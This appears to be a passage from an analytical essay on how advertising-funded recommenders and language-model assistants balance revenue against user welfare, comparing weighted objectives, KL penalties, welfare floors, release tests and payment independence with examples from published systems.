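| Revenue plus user value | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue alone | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
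| Revenue plus clicks and long clicks, equally weighted across campaigns | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

With user value in the reward, the changes in revenue and ad views were not statistically significant, while the click rate rose by almost 10 percent. The paper regards even a 0.5 percent gain as substantial. Across the whole platform, revenue rose by 0.27 percent and the click rate by 1.62 percent. With revenue alone in the reward, revenue rose by 0.23 percent, but every measure of engagement fell. The paper doesn't say whether that revenue gain was significant, and it is about the same size as the revenue change that was not significant when the reward included user value.

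These figures are consistent with a front that is flat near its ends. Moving from revenue alone to the main reward cost 0.39 percentage points of revenue and added more than 10 points to the click rate. Moving from there to the third reward cost another 1.13 points of revenue and added only 1.3 points to the click rate. An engineer could fairly say that the first move gave up almost no revenue and that any objective that misses this gain in clicks is badly designed.

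The third reward also shows that results can worsen on a goal the formula omits. It gives no credit for conversions beyond what advertisers pay for them, and the conversion rate fell by 1.05 percent while clicks rose sharply. When the team rewarded conversions specifically in conversion campaigns, the conversion rate there went from 1.09 percent below the hand-tuned level to 0.28 percent above it, but the revenue gain in those campaigns shrank from 1.20 to 0.17 percent.

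The experiment does not measure the harm from a revenue term, however, because every version included revenue in the reward. Nor did the team measure user welfare. Their "user value" consists entirely of predicted clicks and conversions on ads, which are also what advertisers buy. In a click campaign, expected revenue is the bid times the click probability. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding 1.0 times the click probability has the same effect as raising every advertiser's bid by 1.0. This helps low bidders with attractive ads, which users may well prefer, but more clicks don't necessarily leave anyone better off. For example, if someone came to Pinterest for kitchen ideas and bought a blender they didn't need, the visit would count as a success on all three measures.

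The results have two further limitations. The network optimizes only the immediate reward, and Yang and colleagues leave long-term effects to future work. The network also applies different weights to different people. For users with a history of clicking, it raised the weight on clicks and lowered the reserve price. The reserve price tended to be higher for users with a history of buying, which Yang and colleagues explain by saying that buyers are worth more to advertisers. The exchange rate between user value and money therefore varies from user to user, even though the network optimizes the same reward for everyone.

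### Holding a language model near its starting point

With language models, the KL penalty gives developers a second way to limit harm. Alibaba's *LLM-Auction* includes it in an objective with three parts. The first adds up each advertiser's bid times the probability that the user clicks on its ad. The second subtracts penalties for inserting ads badly, which in the experiments are 10 times the square of the number of ads, plus 500 for a formatting error. The third subtracts β times the KL divergence from the model before any auction training.

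The solution to such a problem has a simple form. Let r(y) be the reward for output y, meaning everything in the objective except the KL term, and let ref(y) be the output's probability under the reference model. Define a new distribution by

best(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective for any model then becomes

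β × ln Z − β × KL(model, best)

Only the last part depends on the model. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means the model matches "best".

This limits how much the reward can change the probability of any event, such as "the answer recommends Birch". If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the change is at most B/(4β). To see why, suppose the reward is multiplied by a number t that rises gradually from 0 to 1. At each value of t, the event's probability changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, divided by β. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are at most 1/2 for the yes-or-no event and B/2 for the reward. The rate is therefore at most B/(4β), and since t rises by 1, so is the total change.

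If two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0, then B = 1. At β = 10, the probability of the rewarded answer rises to 52.5 percent, a change of 2.5 points, and the bound is also 2.5 points. At β = 1, it rises to 73.1 percent, a change of 23.1 points, and the bound is 25 points.

This result is attractive to a deployer that wants to promise something, because it doesn't require a measure of welfare. The proof also works with welfare in place of the event, since any quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2. Average welfare, however it is defined on that scale, therefore cannot fall more than B/(4β) below that of the reference model. Rare disasters also stay rare, because no output's probability can grow by a factor of more than e^(B/β), which is an increase of about 10.5 percent at B = 1 and β = 10.

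The setup in *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to these conditions. A language model writes an ad for a product, a separate rule sets the price, and both adapt to what sells. The model's objective is expected revenue minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which stays fixed. Prices run from 0 to 1, so B = 1. In a simulator built from marketplace data, the trained model raised expected revenue by 5.81 percent over the original model under the same learned pricing, with gains on 91 of 100 products. The gains were 5.69 and 5.18 percent in two artificial markets and 55.96 percent in a third, where they came entirely from the model writing more often in a way that the market rewarded.

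Barro and colleagues add the KL penalty to keep the text fluent and coherent, and their objective has no term for whether the buyer is happy with the purchase. The penalty also covers only the text, so raising the price doesn't increase it. Even small changes in wording can strongly affect buyers. Barro and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, in which a lender mailed offers to more than 50,000 former clients. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 2 percentage points. A reward for sales encourages wording of this kind, and false claims can also sell.

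### What the penalty limits in LLM-Auction

The experiments in *LLM-Auction* were entirely simulated. The developers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 12,000 questions from invented users and tested it on another 3,000. The model's prompt listed 100 real advertisements from an e-commerce platform, each with a bid drawn at random from 1 to 100. A second copy of the same base model simulated the user.

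By the paper's measures, training benefited everyone. Revenue per query rose from 70.37 to 170.86, the number of ads per answer fell from 4.42 to 2.44, and the share of ads that the simulated users clicked rose from 44 to 76 percent. One example answer, about soups for children and the elderly, ended with an ad for a sofa before training and one for vitamin B12 afterwards. Defenders of weighted objectives can cite these results as the kind of improvement they expect, with more revenue from fewer, more relevant ads.

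The simulated clicks are only moderately reliable. The user model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 75.3 percent of 703 ad placements. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Training also made the answers depend on money. Before training, a higher bid had no meaningful effect on an ad's clicks, but after three rounds, higher bids consistently won more of them. The average bid on clicked ads, which was also the price advertisers paid per click, was 91.84, compared with about 50 for all ads in the pool. One test question asked for herbal teas suitable for middle-aged and elderly people. When a product called Progesterone Tea bid 1 and an American ginseng tea bid 41, the trained model recommended the ginseng. When the bid for Progesterone Tea rose to 100, the model answered the same question by recommending that tea instead, as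 a blend "specially designed for middle-aged and senior women." The paper rightly presents this as evidence that the auction works, but the result also clearly violates payment independence.

The KL bound offers little protection in this setting, partly because the bids are so large. An answer with a single ad can earn a reward of up to about 100, and the developers set β to 0.1. With these values, the bound B/(4β) is 250, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. Holding every change to 2.5 percentage points with B = 100 would require a β of 1,000. Bids would then hardly affect the answers, and advertisers would have little reason to bid. The penalty limits harm only by limiting all influence, so a deployer can't sell a lot of influence and keep a tight bound.

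The training procedure also departs from the theory. The stated objective penalizes distance from the original model, but each round of training penalizes distance from the previous round's model, so small changes can add up. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, ten rounds at β = 10 would have the same effect as one round at β = 1. In the two-answer example, the rewarded answer would go from 50 to 73.1 percent instead of 52.5. After a hundred rounds it would be above 99.99 percent, although no single round would have moved it by more than 2.5 points. Barro and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original model as the reference throughout.

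In each round, the model also learns only from which of five sampled answers scored highest, and once the winning margin passes a threshold, its size has no effect. The training loss keeps falling as the model separates the winner further from the losers, so β slows the separation but doesn't limit it. The formula for the optimum describes the training objective more accurately than it describes the trained model.

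The reward does not directly measure whether users are better off. The nearest substitute is the penalty for too many ads, which works like a reserve price. The penalty is 10 points for the first ad in an answer, another 30 for the second, 50 for the third and 70 for the fourth. An ad that bids less than 10 is never worth including, even if every user would click on it, while an ad that bids 100 and has a 76 percent chance of a click is worth including even as the fourth. The penalty reduces clutter, which users presumably like, by favoring the advertisers who pay most.

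### Other auctions for generated text

*Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reviews several alternatives to selling influence over a whole answer. Advertisers might bid to influence each successive token (a word or piece of a word), or to have the system retrieve their ad and work it into the response. They might also bid for space in a summary of several ads, or for changes to a text the model first wrote neutrally.

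In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai (2026) object that existing designs mostly count only the value to advertisers and can force irrelevant ads into a response. Their auction lets ordinary sources, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with the ads for each segment of the answer. An ad qualifies only if its bid is at least the value of the ordinary source divided by the ad's relevance. If the ordinary source is worth 1, an ad with relevance 0.25 must bid at least 4, and one with relevance 0.05 at least 20. Each qualifying source's chance of selection follows the formula for "best" above, with relevance in place of the reference probability.

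This gives users something that *LLM-Auction* doesn't, because the objective assigns value to an answer without ads. But an advertiser with any relevance at all can still pass the relevance test by bidding enough. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the result toward a baseline that already includes every ad whose bid qualified. Even under an extremely strong penalty, each of those ads could still be chosen, with a chance proportional to its relevance. Han and Dai judge quality by how similar in meaning the result is to an answer without ads, so an answer could score well even if it replaced one hotel's name with another's.

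*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* comes closest to the textbook weighted sum and tests a range of weights on answer quality. Raising the weight always improved quality and reduced revenue, but the size of the loss depended on how much the answers that attracted clicks differed from the answers that users liked. Revenue fell to zero as quality rose when the two were very different, but stayed high even with good answers when they were similar. The same weight can therefore cost a company little revenue in one market and most of it in another, so a deployer has to learn which kind of market it is in.

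The quality measure here is also narrower than user welfare, since a language model scored the answers for relevance and coherence. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a credible and useful place to donate during a humanitarian crisis. At the highest level of sponsorship, the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer. The answer is still relevant and coherent, and the Red Cross may be an excellent choice, but this kind of score would be just as high if a less effective charity had bought the position.

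### When the deployer's own interest is enough

A defender of weighted objectives can also reply that, even where the formula has no good term for user welfare, a deployer that annoys its users will lose them, so its long-run revenue already depends partly on serving their interests. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically. For each query from a user who doesn't pay, an AI search company chooses between an answer with ads and one without. Ads earn money at once but make the user more likely to leave for good. Answers without ads improve the user's experience over time, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

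In this model, the company's best policy is to show ads only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an answer without them. Stronger competitors and a more patient company both shift the choice toward answers without ads. In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, always showing ads brought in money early but slowed subscriptions and drove users away. The direction of these results follows largely from the assumption that people leave when they see too many ads. The model also assumes that users who see more ads need less good experience before subscribing, which favors showing ads because the company can profit from the irritation.

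An appendix asks when the policy that maximizes the company's revenue is also the one that maximizes social welfare, defined as the company's payoff plus the user's benefit. Let D be the difference in long-run value to the company between showing ads on a query and not showing them. Let u be the most that a user can gain or lose on one query, and d the discount factor, which says how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. Let E be the larger of u and the biggest gap between welfare and company payoff in any period of a subscription. The two policies are certain to agree whenever

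|D| > 2u + (2d / (1 − d)) × E

With d = 0.95, the value in the simulations, the right-hand side is at least 40 times u. If a user has at most one cent at stake in a query, the theorem guarantees agreement only where the choice is worth more than 40 cents to the company. The policies may also agree below that level.

Agreement in this sense does not rule out harm to users. If ads are profitable enough, the welfare-maximizing policy shows them because the company gains more than the user could lose. Welfare here is a weighted sum with λ = 1, measured in money, and the bound for that case guarantees only that users lose no more than the company gains.

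The argument from long-run revenue also depends on users reacting to what the deployer does. People can see that an answer contains ads, and they may leave if there are too many. But a traveler who never learns that a quieter hotel was available won't leave over the omission, so the deployer loses no revenue by it.

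## The case for a floor under user welfare

When a training objective combines user welfare and revenue in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in revenue can outweigh any loss to the user, however small the weight on revenue. Supporters of a floor would instead set a minimum level of user welfare and let the system pursue revenue only among the policies that meet it.

### Maximizing revenue above the floor

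Engineers write this problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step of a Markov decision process, the system takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version keeps a second running total and requires its expected value to stay within a limit. In a feed, the state might include the user's history and the available items, and the action might be choosing which slots on the next screen show ads. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (Peng, Guo and colleagues, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, 2024).

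With average revenue R and average user welfare U both totaled over the whole interaction, and a floor F, the problem is to

maximize R subject to U ≥ F

*Constrained reinforcement learning* means training a policy to solve such a problem by trial and error. The usual method moves the constraint into the objective:

R + μ × (U − F)

Here μ (mu) is the *multiplier*, also called a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on welfare that the method adjusts automatically and that can't go below zero. Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm holds μ fixed and changes the policy to raise R + μU. Then it measures welfare under the new policy and updates the multiplier:

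new μ = max(0, μ + s × (F − U))

where s is a step size. If the policy breaches the floor, F − U is positive and the multiplier rises, so the next policy update puts more weight on users. If there is slack, the multiplier falls and the next update puts more weight on revenue.

In the earlier example, U = 1 − x² and R = x, where x measures how far a page leans toward sponsors. For a given multiplier, R + μU is highest at x = 1/(2μ). Suppose the floor is 0.99, the multiplier starts at 4 and s is 100. The first policy has x = 0.125 and welfare of 0.984, so the multiplier rises to 4.56. That brings x down to 0.110 and welfare up to 0.988, and the multiplier rises to 4.76. The process settles at a multiplier of 5, with x = 0.1 and welfare at exactly 0.99.

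A fixed weight of λ = 0.2 on revenue gives the same policy as the floor, because multiplying welfare by 5 has the same effect as dividing revenue by 5. In this example, the floor is equivalent to a fixed weight on any given day, but the two give different policies as soon as advertisers change what they pay.

### When advertisers pay more

Suppose advertisers triple their bids, so that R = 3x. With the weight fixed at 0.2, the system now maximizes 1 − x² + 0.6x, so x rises to 0.3 and welfare falls to 0.91. With the floor, the multiplier rises from 5 to 15, x stays at 0.1 and welfare stays at 0.99. Revenue triples under the floor, from 0.1 to 0.3, but it would have reached 0.9 under the fixed weight. Because the floor makes the deployer give up two-thirds of what it could have earned, there is good reason to expect pressure to weaken it when the advertising market is strong.

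A live system in an Android app store with about 40 million monthly users responds to advertisers in this way. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment on more than five million people that varied the number of sponsored search results from one to six. Showing six instead of one raised revenue per user by 43 percent and cut app installs from search by up to 5 percent. The store then deployed an algorithm that chooses the number of ads for each query based on installs plus a fixed weight times revenue, with installs and revenue estimated from recent outcomes. In an illustrative calculation, the algorithm shows six ads on searches for a brand's name while the brand is advertising on them, and two a day later, when the brand has stopped. The deployed system's ad counts shifted in the same direction.

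These shifts may not have hurt anyone. Installs were also higher when the brand advertised, regardless of the number of ads. The algorithm earned about as much as always showing five ads and produced about 3 percent more installs. But the weight applies to all revenue, whatever its source. If bids rose and the ads became no more relevant, the formula would still tend to show more ads. A floor on installs would stop this increase once installs fell to that level.

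The floor is worse for users than the fixed weight when advertisers bid less. If bids fell to a third of their original level, x would fall to 0.033 and welfare would rise to 0.999 under the fixed weight. Under the floor, the deployer would still lower welfare to 0.99, but would earn only a third of the original revenue by doing so.

### The deployer takes the slack

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) distinguishes active constraints from inactive ones. A constraint is active when the best solution is exactly at the limit. If raising revenue always lowers welfare, a floor that allows some sponsorship is active unless it is below the level welfare would fall to if the company maximized revenue with no floor. When the floor is active, maximizing revenue lowers welfare all the way to it. Suppose a company's system delivers welfare of 0.999 and the company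 adopts a floor of 0.99 as a safeguard. If it also starts maximizing revenue subject to that floor, training will reduce welfare to 0.99 in exchange for more revenue.

An inactive floor gives users even less weight, because its multiplier falls to zero and the objective contains only revenue. This is why the assistant that followed the highest commission could pick Hotel B (worth 0.78) over Hotel A (0.80) and still meet its floor.

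One remedy is to define the floor relative to a baseline, the welfare that a system without the revenue term would deliver. Another is to keep the floor but also give welfare some positive weight in the objective, so that gains above the floor still count.

The multiplier method also has trouble when the choices are discrete. The search page described earlier could show no ads (welfare of 0.80 and no revenue), one ad (0.70 and $0.40) or a full set (0.60 and $1.00). If everyone must see the same layout, a floor of 0.70 selects the page with one ad, which no fixed weight could do. But the multiplier method maximizes a weighted sum at every step, so it can't select that page either. When the multiplier is just above 5, the method selects the page with no ads, which puts welfare above the floor, so the multiplier falls. Once it drops below 5, the method selects the full set, which puts welfare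 below the floor, so the multiplier rises again. Welfare averages 0.70 over time, but at any given step it is either 0.80 or 0.60. If training stops when the full set is selected, the deployer launches a page that breaches the floor.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises this problem for language models. Multiplier methods guarantee only that the constraint holds on average, it argues, and engineers cannot average the parameters of a large model to obtain a policy with that property. Its alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only below the limit. In the notation used here, the objective would be

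R − P × max(0, F − U)

With P above 6, this objective selects the page with one ad. That page earns $0.40 and has no penalty, while the full page earns $1.00 but has a penalty of more than 0.60. The engineers still have to choose P, and if they set it too low, the system will breach the floor whenever the extra revenue exceeds the penalty.

### Guardrails at YouTube

YouTube has tested an automatic floor on live traffic. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Constraint Targeting, a method for keeping secondary metrics above set levels, called guardrails, when engineers change something else in the system. YouTube's ranking formula contains an adjustable weight for each guarded metric. ACT uses a repeated grid search, instead of gradual multiplier updates, to look for the smallest weights that satisfy every guardrail. If the original ranking already meets a guardrail,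 the weight for that metric is zero.

To predict the effect of a set of weights, YouTube shows randomly chosen pairs of videos in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests and records how people respond. For each candidate set of weights, ACT finds which video in each pair the formula would rank higher and averages the metric over those videos. Across 100 past A/B tests, this offline estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the change measured in the live experiment, so a straight-line prediction from it would account for about two-thirds of the variation in live results.

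The team then altered the ranking model in a way known to reduce one guarded metric. In the live experiment, the metric fell by 13.40 percent with a weight set by hand and by 2.25 percent with ACT. ACT prevented most of the drop, but the guardrail did not fully hold, because the remaining drop was nearly three times the 0.8 percent change that routine retraining typically causes. On a second metric, ACT reduced an unintended shift from 0.39 percent to a statistically insignificant 0.03 percent.

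The experiments did not set revenue against welfare. They centered on a model that predicts long-term user satisfaction. Chang and colleagues identify the first guarded metric only as a property of videos, and the second governs how the system ranks different formats. The results suggest that software can hold a metric roughly steady when engineers disturb the system in other ways. A model trained to maximize revenue would be a harder case, because training would constantly push against the welfare floor, and revenue would rise whenever the offline estimate overstated welfare.

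ACT's separate weights for each experimental version would be useful in that case too. YouTube calculates them so that every version satisfies the same guardrails before anyone compares the versions. A guardrail set at a fixed level of welfare would stop small losses from adding up over many launches.

### Floors that protect the business

Many published systems use constrained optimization to balance advertising against user experience, but the constraint often protects the company's income. *Cross DQN* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Chinese e-commerce company Meituan places ads in a feed that serves more than 300 million customers. It uses a constrained Markov decision process whose reward adds advertising revenue, the fees Meituan earns on orders, and a weighted score for user experience. That score is 2 if the user clicks and orders, 1 if the user only clicks, and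 0 otherwise. The constraint keeps the share of ads in the feed close to a target over each week "to ensure stable ads revenue."

This constraint sets a minimum and a maximum number of ads, and the maximum gives users some protection from clutter. User experience has a weight but no floor, and Liao and colleagues found that raising the weight improved the experience score but reduced advertising revenue. In a live test against fixed ad positions, with the same total share of ads, better placement raised ad revenue by 12.9 percent, fees by 10.2 percent and the experience score by 9.1 percent. However, the experience score counts orders, and Meituan earns a fee on each order.

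Chen, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds*, come closer to a limit on the user's behalf. Their system for the shopping app Taobao caps the share of ads, keeps ads out of the first few positions and requires a minimum gap between them. Chen and colleagues justify the position rules by user experience, and the cap partly by the harm that too many ads could do to recommendations. A controller enforces the cap much as a multiplier would. Each request must offer a certain gain per ad before the system shows ads on it, and the controller updates that threshold at regular intervals:

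new threshold = old threshold × (1 + γ × (actual ad share / target share − 1))

With γ at 0.5, a target of 10 percent and an actual share of 11 percent, the threshold rises by 5 percent. In live tests on six Taobao pages, advertising revenue was 3.58 to 11.64 percent higher than with fixed ad positions, and the value of goods sold was 1.01 to 8.65 percent higher. This kind of limit is practical because ads are easy to count, but a count doesn't distinguish a useful ad from a misleading one.

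Other systems explicitly protect the business. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) uses a multiplier to limit what the company spends on rewards that encourage people to engage. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (Basu, Chatterjee and Saha, 2016) ranks a social-media feed by maximizing expected clicks, a proxy for user welfare, while keeping the company's revenue above a floor.

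Basu and colleagues' arrangement, a revenue floor, can be better or worse for users than a welfare floor, depending on the advertising market. In the running example, a revenue floor of 0.1 gives x = 0.1 and welfare of 0.99, the same policy as the welfare floor. If bids triple, the system needs only x = 0.033 to earn its minimum, and welfare rises to 0.999. If bids fall to a third, it needs x = 0.3, and welfare drops to 0.91. A revenue floor therefore passes the gains and losses from changes in the market to users, while a welfare floor leaves them with the deployer. Only a welfare floor supports a promise to users that still holds when the company is short of money.

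### Letting revenue break ties

A stricter rule ranks the goals instead of trading one off against the other. Under *lexicographic ordering*, the system first finds the options that are best for the user and uses revenue only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The assistant recommends Hotel A over Hotel B however much commission B pays, because A is worth 0.02 more to the traveler. If a third hotel were also worth 0.80 and paid a commission, the assistant would recommend that one, and the traveler would lose nothing.

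If the deployer raises the floor to the highest attainable welfare, the result is a lexicographic ordering, in which revenue only breaks ties between options that are equally good for users. This removes the deployer's room to trade welfare for revenue, but it can also remove nearly all the revenue. In the example with U = 1 − x², only x = 0 is best for users, so the deployer earns nothing no matter how much advertisers bid. Exact ties are also rare, because a model that predicts welfare to several decimal places will almost always score two hotels differently, even if no traveler could tell them apart.

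A practical version therefore needs a tolerance. The system might treat every option within 0.01 of the best as tied and choose the most profitable. Users then lose at most 0.01 on each request, however much advertisers pay. This is stronger than a floor under the average, because a gain for one traveler can't offset a loss of more than 0.01 for another. If welfare estimates can be wrong by up to δ in either direction, the possible loss grows by as much as 2δ, as with the weighted sum. Making the tolerance much smaller than the measurement error thus adds little protection and reduces revenue.

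The app store's algorithm instead favors users only in near ties. Its main score is a weighted sum of installs and revenue, and a tiny deduction for each ad tips the result toward showing fewer ads when options score almost the same.

### A test before release

Training under a constraint doesn't prove that the finished model meets it. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed that a training algorithm should limit the probability of returning a model that breaks the user's requirements. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. Let D be the training data, a(D) the model that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of bad behavior that is zero or less when the model is acceptable. The requirement is

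Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept, such as 5 percent. For a welfare floor, g would be F − U.

The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to calculate a cautious upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company has to collect more data, change the requirement or keep its old system.

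In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods noticeably overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent probability.

In another demonstration, Thomas and colleagues trained programs to calculate insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm used a weight, in the form of a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective, yet it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm used a floor. It had to show, with high confidence, that a new policy would not make low blood sugar more common than the old one did. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that failed this requirement, and it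 could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. The requirement is a baseline guarantee in which the old policy is the baseline and the margin is zero.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extended the approach to language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used a multiplier to maximize the first while limiting the second. Training used a deliberately pessimistic limit, adding a margin to the estimated average harm so that the finished model would be more likely to pass. The final test, on held-out prompts, required that

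average harm score + t × σ / √m ≤ limit

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of test prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level.

With a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so it barely establishes the promised rate. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five increasingly strict limits on Llama 3.2-3B, once each. The new method met all five, while an ordinary multiplier method without the final test missed the two strictest. The stricter training did not make the answers less useful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful 55 percent of the time and less helpful 30 percent of the time.

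Neither paper tested a revenue objective, but the procedure also applies to one. Suppose a company wants 95 percent confidence that average user welfare is above a floor of 0.75, and welfare scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured average must be at least 0.767 with 800 test requests, or 0.758 with 4,000. Users get a little more than the floor because the company is uncertain of the true average, and a company that collects more data can move closer to the floor.

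The guarantee has conditions that matter more in advertising than in a laboratory. It covers only the average learned harm score, not harm itself, and it assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Advertisers enter, leave and change their bids every day, so a certificate issued under last month's payments is weak evidence about an assistant that responds to this month's. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. If a company submits 20 models that fall just below the floor, each with a 5 percent chance of passing on fresh data, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

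### Filters that count total welfare

Some designs check each ad instead of the whole policy. Han and Dai's auction, for example, sets a minimum bid that rises as an ad's relevance falls. They prove that an advertiser who bids truthfully clears this minimum exactly when including the ad raises "social welfare".

Han and Dai's main test used a question about what to visit in Hawaii. The ordinary source had a relevance of 0.80, and five ads ranged from 0.49 to 0.67. With their settings, the first round admits an airline and a lodging company, which both bid 3 and needed to bid at least 2.70 and 2.50, respectively. It excludes a restaurant guide, an energy company and the skin-care brand NovaSkin. Compared with an earlier auction that put an ad in every sentence, the filter cut ads per answer from 3.00 to 2.15 and raised revenue per ad from 1.13 to 1.64. The answers were also closer in meaning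 to answers without ads.

But the filter sets a floor under the combined benefit to advertisers and readers, so a high enough bid gets an ad through. NovaSkin, the least relevant ad, bid 2 and would have qualified with a bid of about 3.42. If only relevance to the reader counted, none of the five ads would have qualified, because the ordinary source was more relevant than any of them. That version would protect readers by this measure, but the deployer would have had no ads to sell.

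### Users below the average

The most serious weakness of an ordinary floor is that it constrains average welfare. Suppose a new version makes 90 percent of users better off by 0.02 and 10 percent worse off by 0.10. Average welfare rises by 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, so the new version passes any floor the old one passed, even though it harms one user in ten. It also passes a baseline guarantee with a margin of zero if the old version is the baseline.

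Peng and colleagues call the same problem in language models "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though half its answers are unsafe. They also trained a real model that started with an acceptable average but nearly half its answers unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the model already satisfied the constraint.

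Maximizing revenue tends to make the problem worse by concentrating harm on the most profitable users. Suppose one user in ten is worth ten times as much to advertisers as the others, and welfare for each person is again 1 − x². Under an average floor of 0.99, the most profitable policy leans ten times as far toward sponsors for the valuable users. Their welfare falls to 0.908 while everyone else's is 0.999, and the average is still exactly 0.99. Someone shopping for a mortgage or looking for a lawyer could easily be in the valuable tenth.

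Peng and colleagues' remedy is to penalize every unsafe answer, without letting safe ones offset it. For welfare, the penalty would be the average of max(0, F − W), where F is the floor and W is the welfare of a single user or answer. In their experiments, the safety penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers even when the average was already acceptable. They say that satisfying the constraint on every prompt is extremely hard, if not impossible, so they aim for nearly all prompts.

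A deployer can also set a separate floor for each of several groups, with a multiplier for each floor. Another option is a *tail-risk constraint*, which puts a floor under the average for the worst-off users, such as the lowest tenth. Both would catch the version that harms one user in ten if the deployer could identify those users or measure their loss. An A/B test shows each person only one version, so the deployer can see how the two distributions of scores differ but not which individuals lost. The lowest tenth of scores may consist mostly of people who had a bad trip for unrelated reasons. Group floors avoid this problem for any group the deployer can recognize in its data.

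The amount of data needed depends on the σ/√m term in the release test. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a safety margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence requires about 2,400 welfare measurements. Achieving that margin for each of 20 groups requires about 49,000. If a group makes up 1 percent of users, the deployer would need a random sample of about 240,000 people unless it could recruit the group's members directly. Even a model that meets the floor in every group may fail one of the tests. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing them all, so the deployer must collect still more data or keep welfare well above the floor in every group. A tail-risk constraint on the lowest tenth of outcomes similarly requires more data, because only about a tenth of the measurements fall in that range.

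## The case for answers that do not depend on who pays

A floor on user welfare protects users only as well as the deployer can measure that welfare. Supporters of payment independence would avoid the measurement. They think a hotel's payment should not affect whether the assistant recommends it, even if every test shows that users are just as well off. Rules against bribery work the same way. A judge who takes money from one side has done wrong even if the ruling was correct, and nobody has to prove that an honest judge would have ruled differently.

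There are also practical arguments for independence. It applies to every request, not only on average, and it prevents a cost that A/B tests miss. Suppose an assistant gives hotels a bonus for commission, and Hotel Alder starts paying $21 per booking to keep its place above Hotel Birch. The order is the same as when neither hotel paid, but every booking now costs the hotel $21, and both hotels will probably raise their prices to recover some of that. Both groups of users in an A/B test face the same higher prices, so the test doesn't detect the harm.

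### Payment as a protected attribute

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning ask, for example, how to stop a lender's model from depending on an applicant's race or sex, which they call *protected attributes*. Their tools also work when the attribute is whether a company pays the deployer. Suppose an assistant recommends hotels. For each hotel, let S be 1 if it pays the deployer and 0 if it doesn't, let Y be 1 if the assistant recommends it and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be its value to the user.

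*Equal exposure* requires the assistant to recommend the same share of hotels in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

If 100 hotels pay and 300 don't, an assistant that recommends 20 of the paying hotels has to recommend 60 of the others to keep the rates equal. Anyone with a list of sponsors can check this by counting the recommendations.

*Equal treatment at equal quality* applies the same rule separately at each level of quality q:

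P(Y = 1 | S = 1, Q = q) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0, Q = q)

If the assistant recommends half of the good hotels that don't pay, it must recommend half of the good hotels that do. It may recommend poor hotels less often, as long as it recommends paying and non-paying ones at the same rate.

*Counterfactual invariance* compares each hotel with itself. For any request x, the chance of a recommendation must stay the same when engineers change only the payment:

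P(Y = 1 | x, S set to 1) = P(Y = 1 | x, S set to 0)

Suppose the assistant recommends Birch in 260 of 1,000 runs when its records show a commission, and in 200 of 1,000 after engineers delete it. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the assistant violates the rule that a commission must not change how often it recommends a product. Payment independence extends this rule to the assistant's whole output and to every combination of payments.

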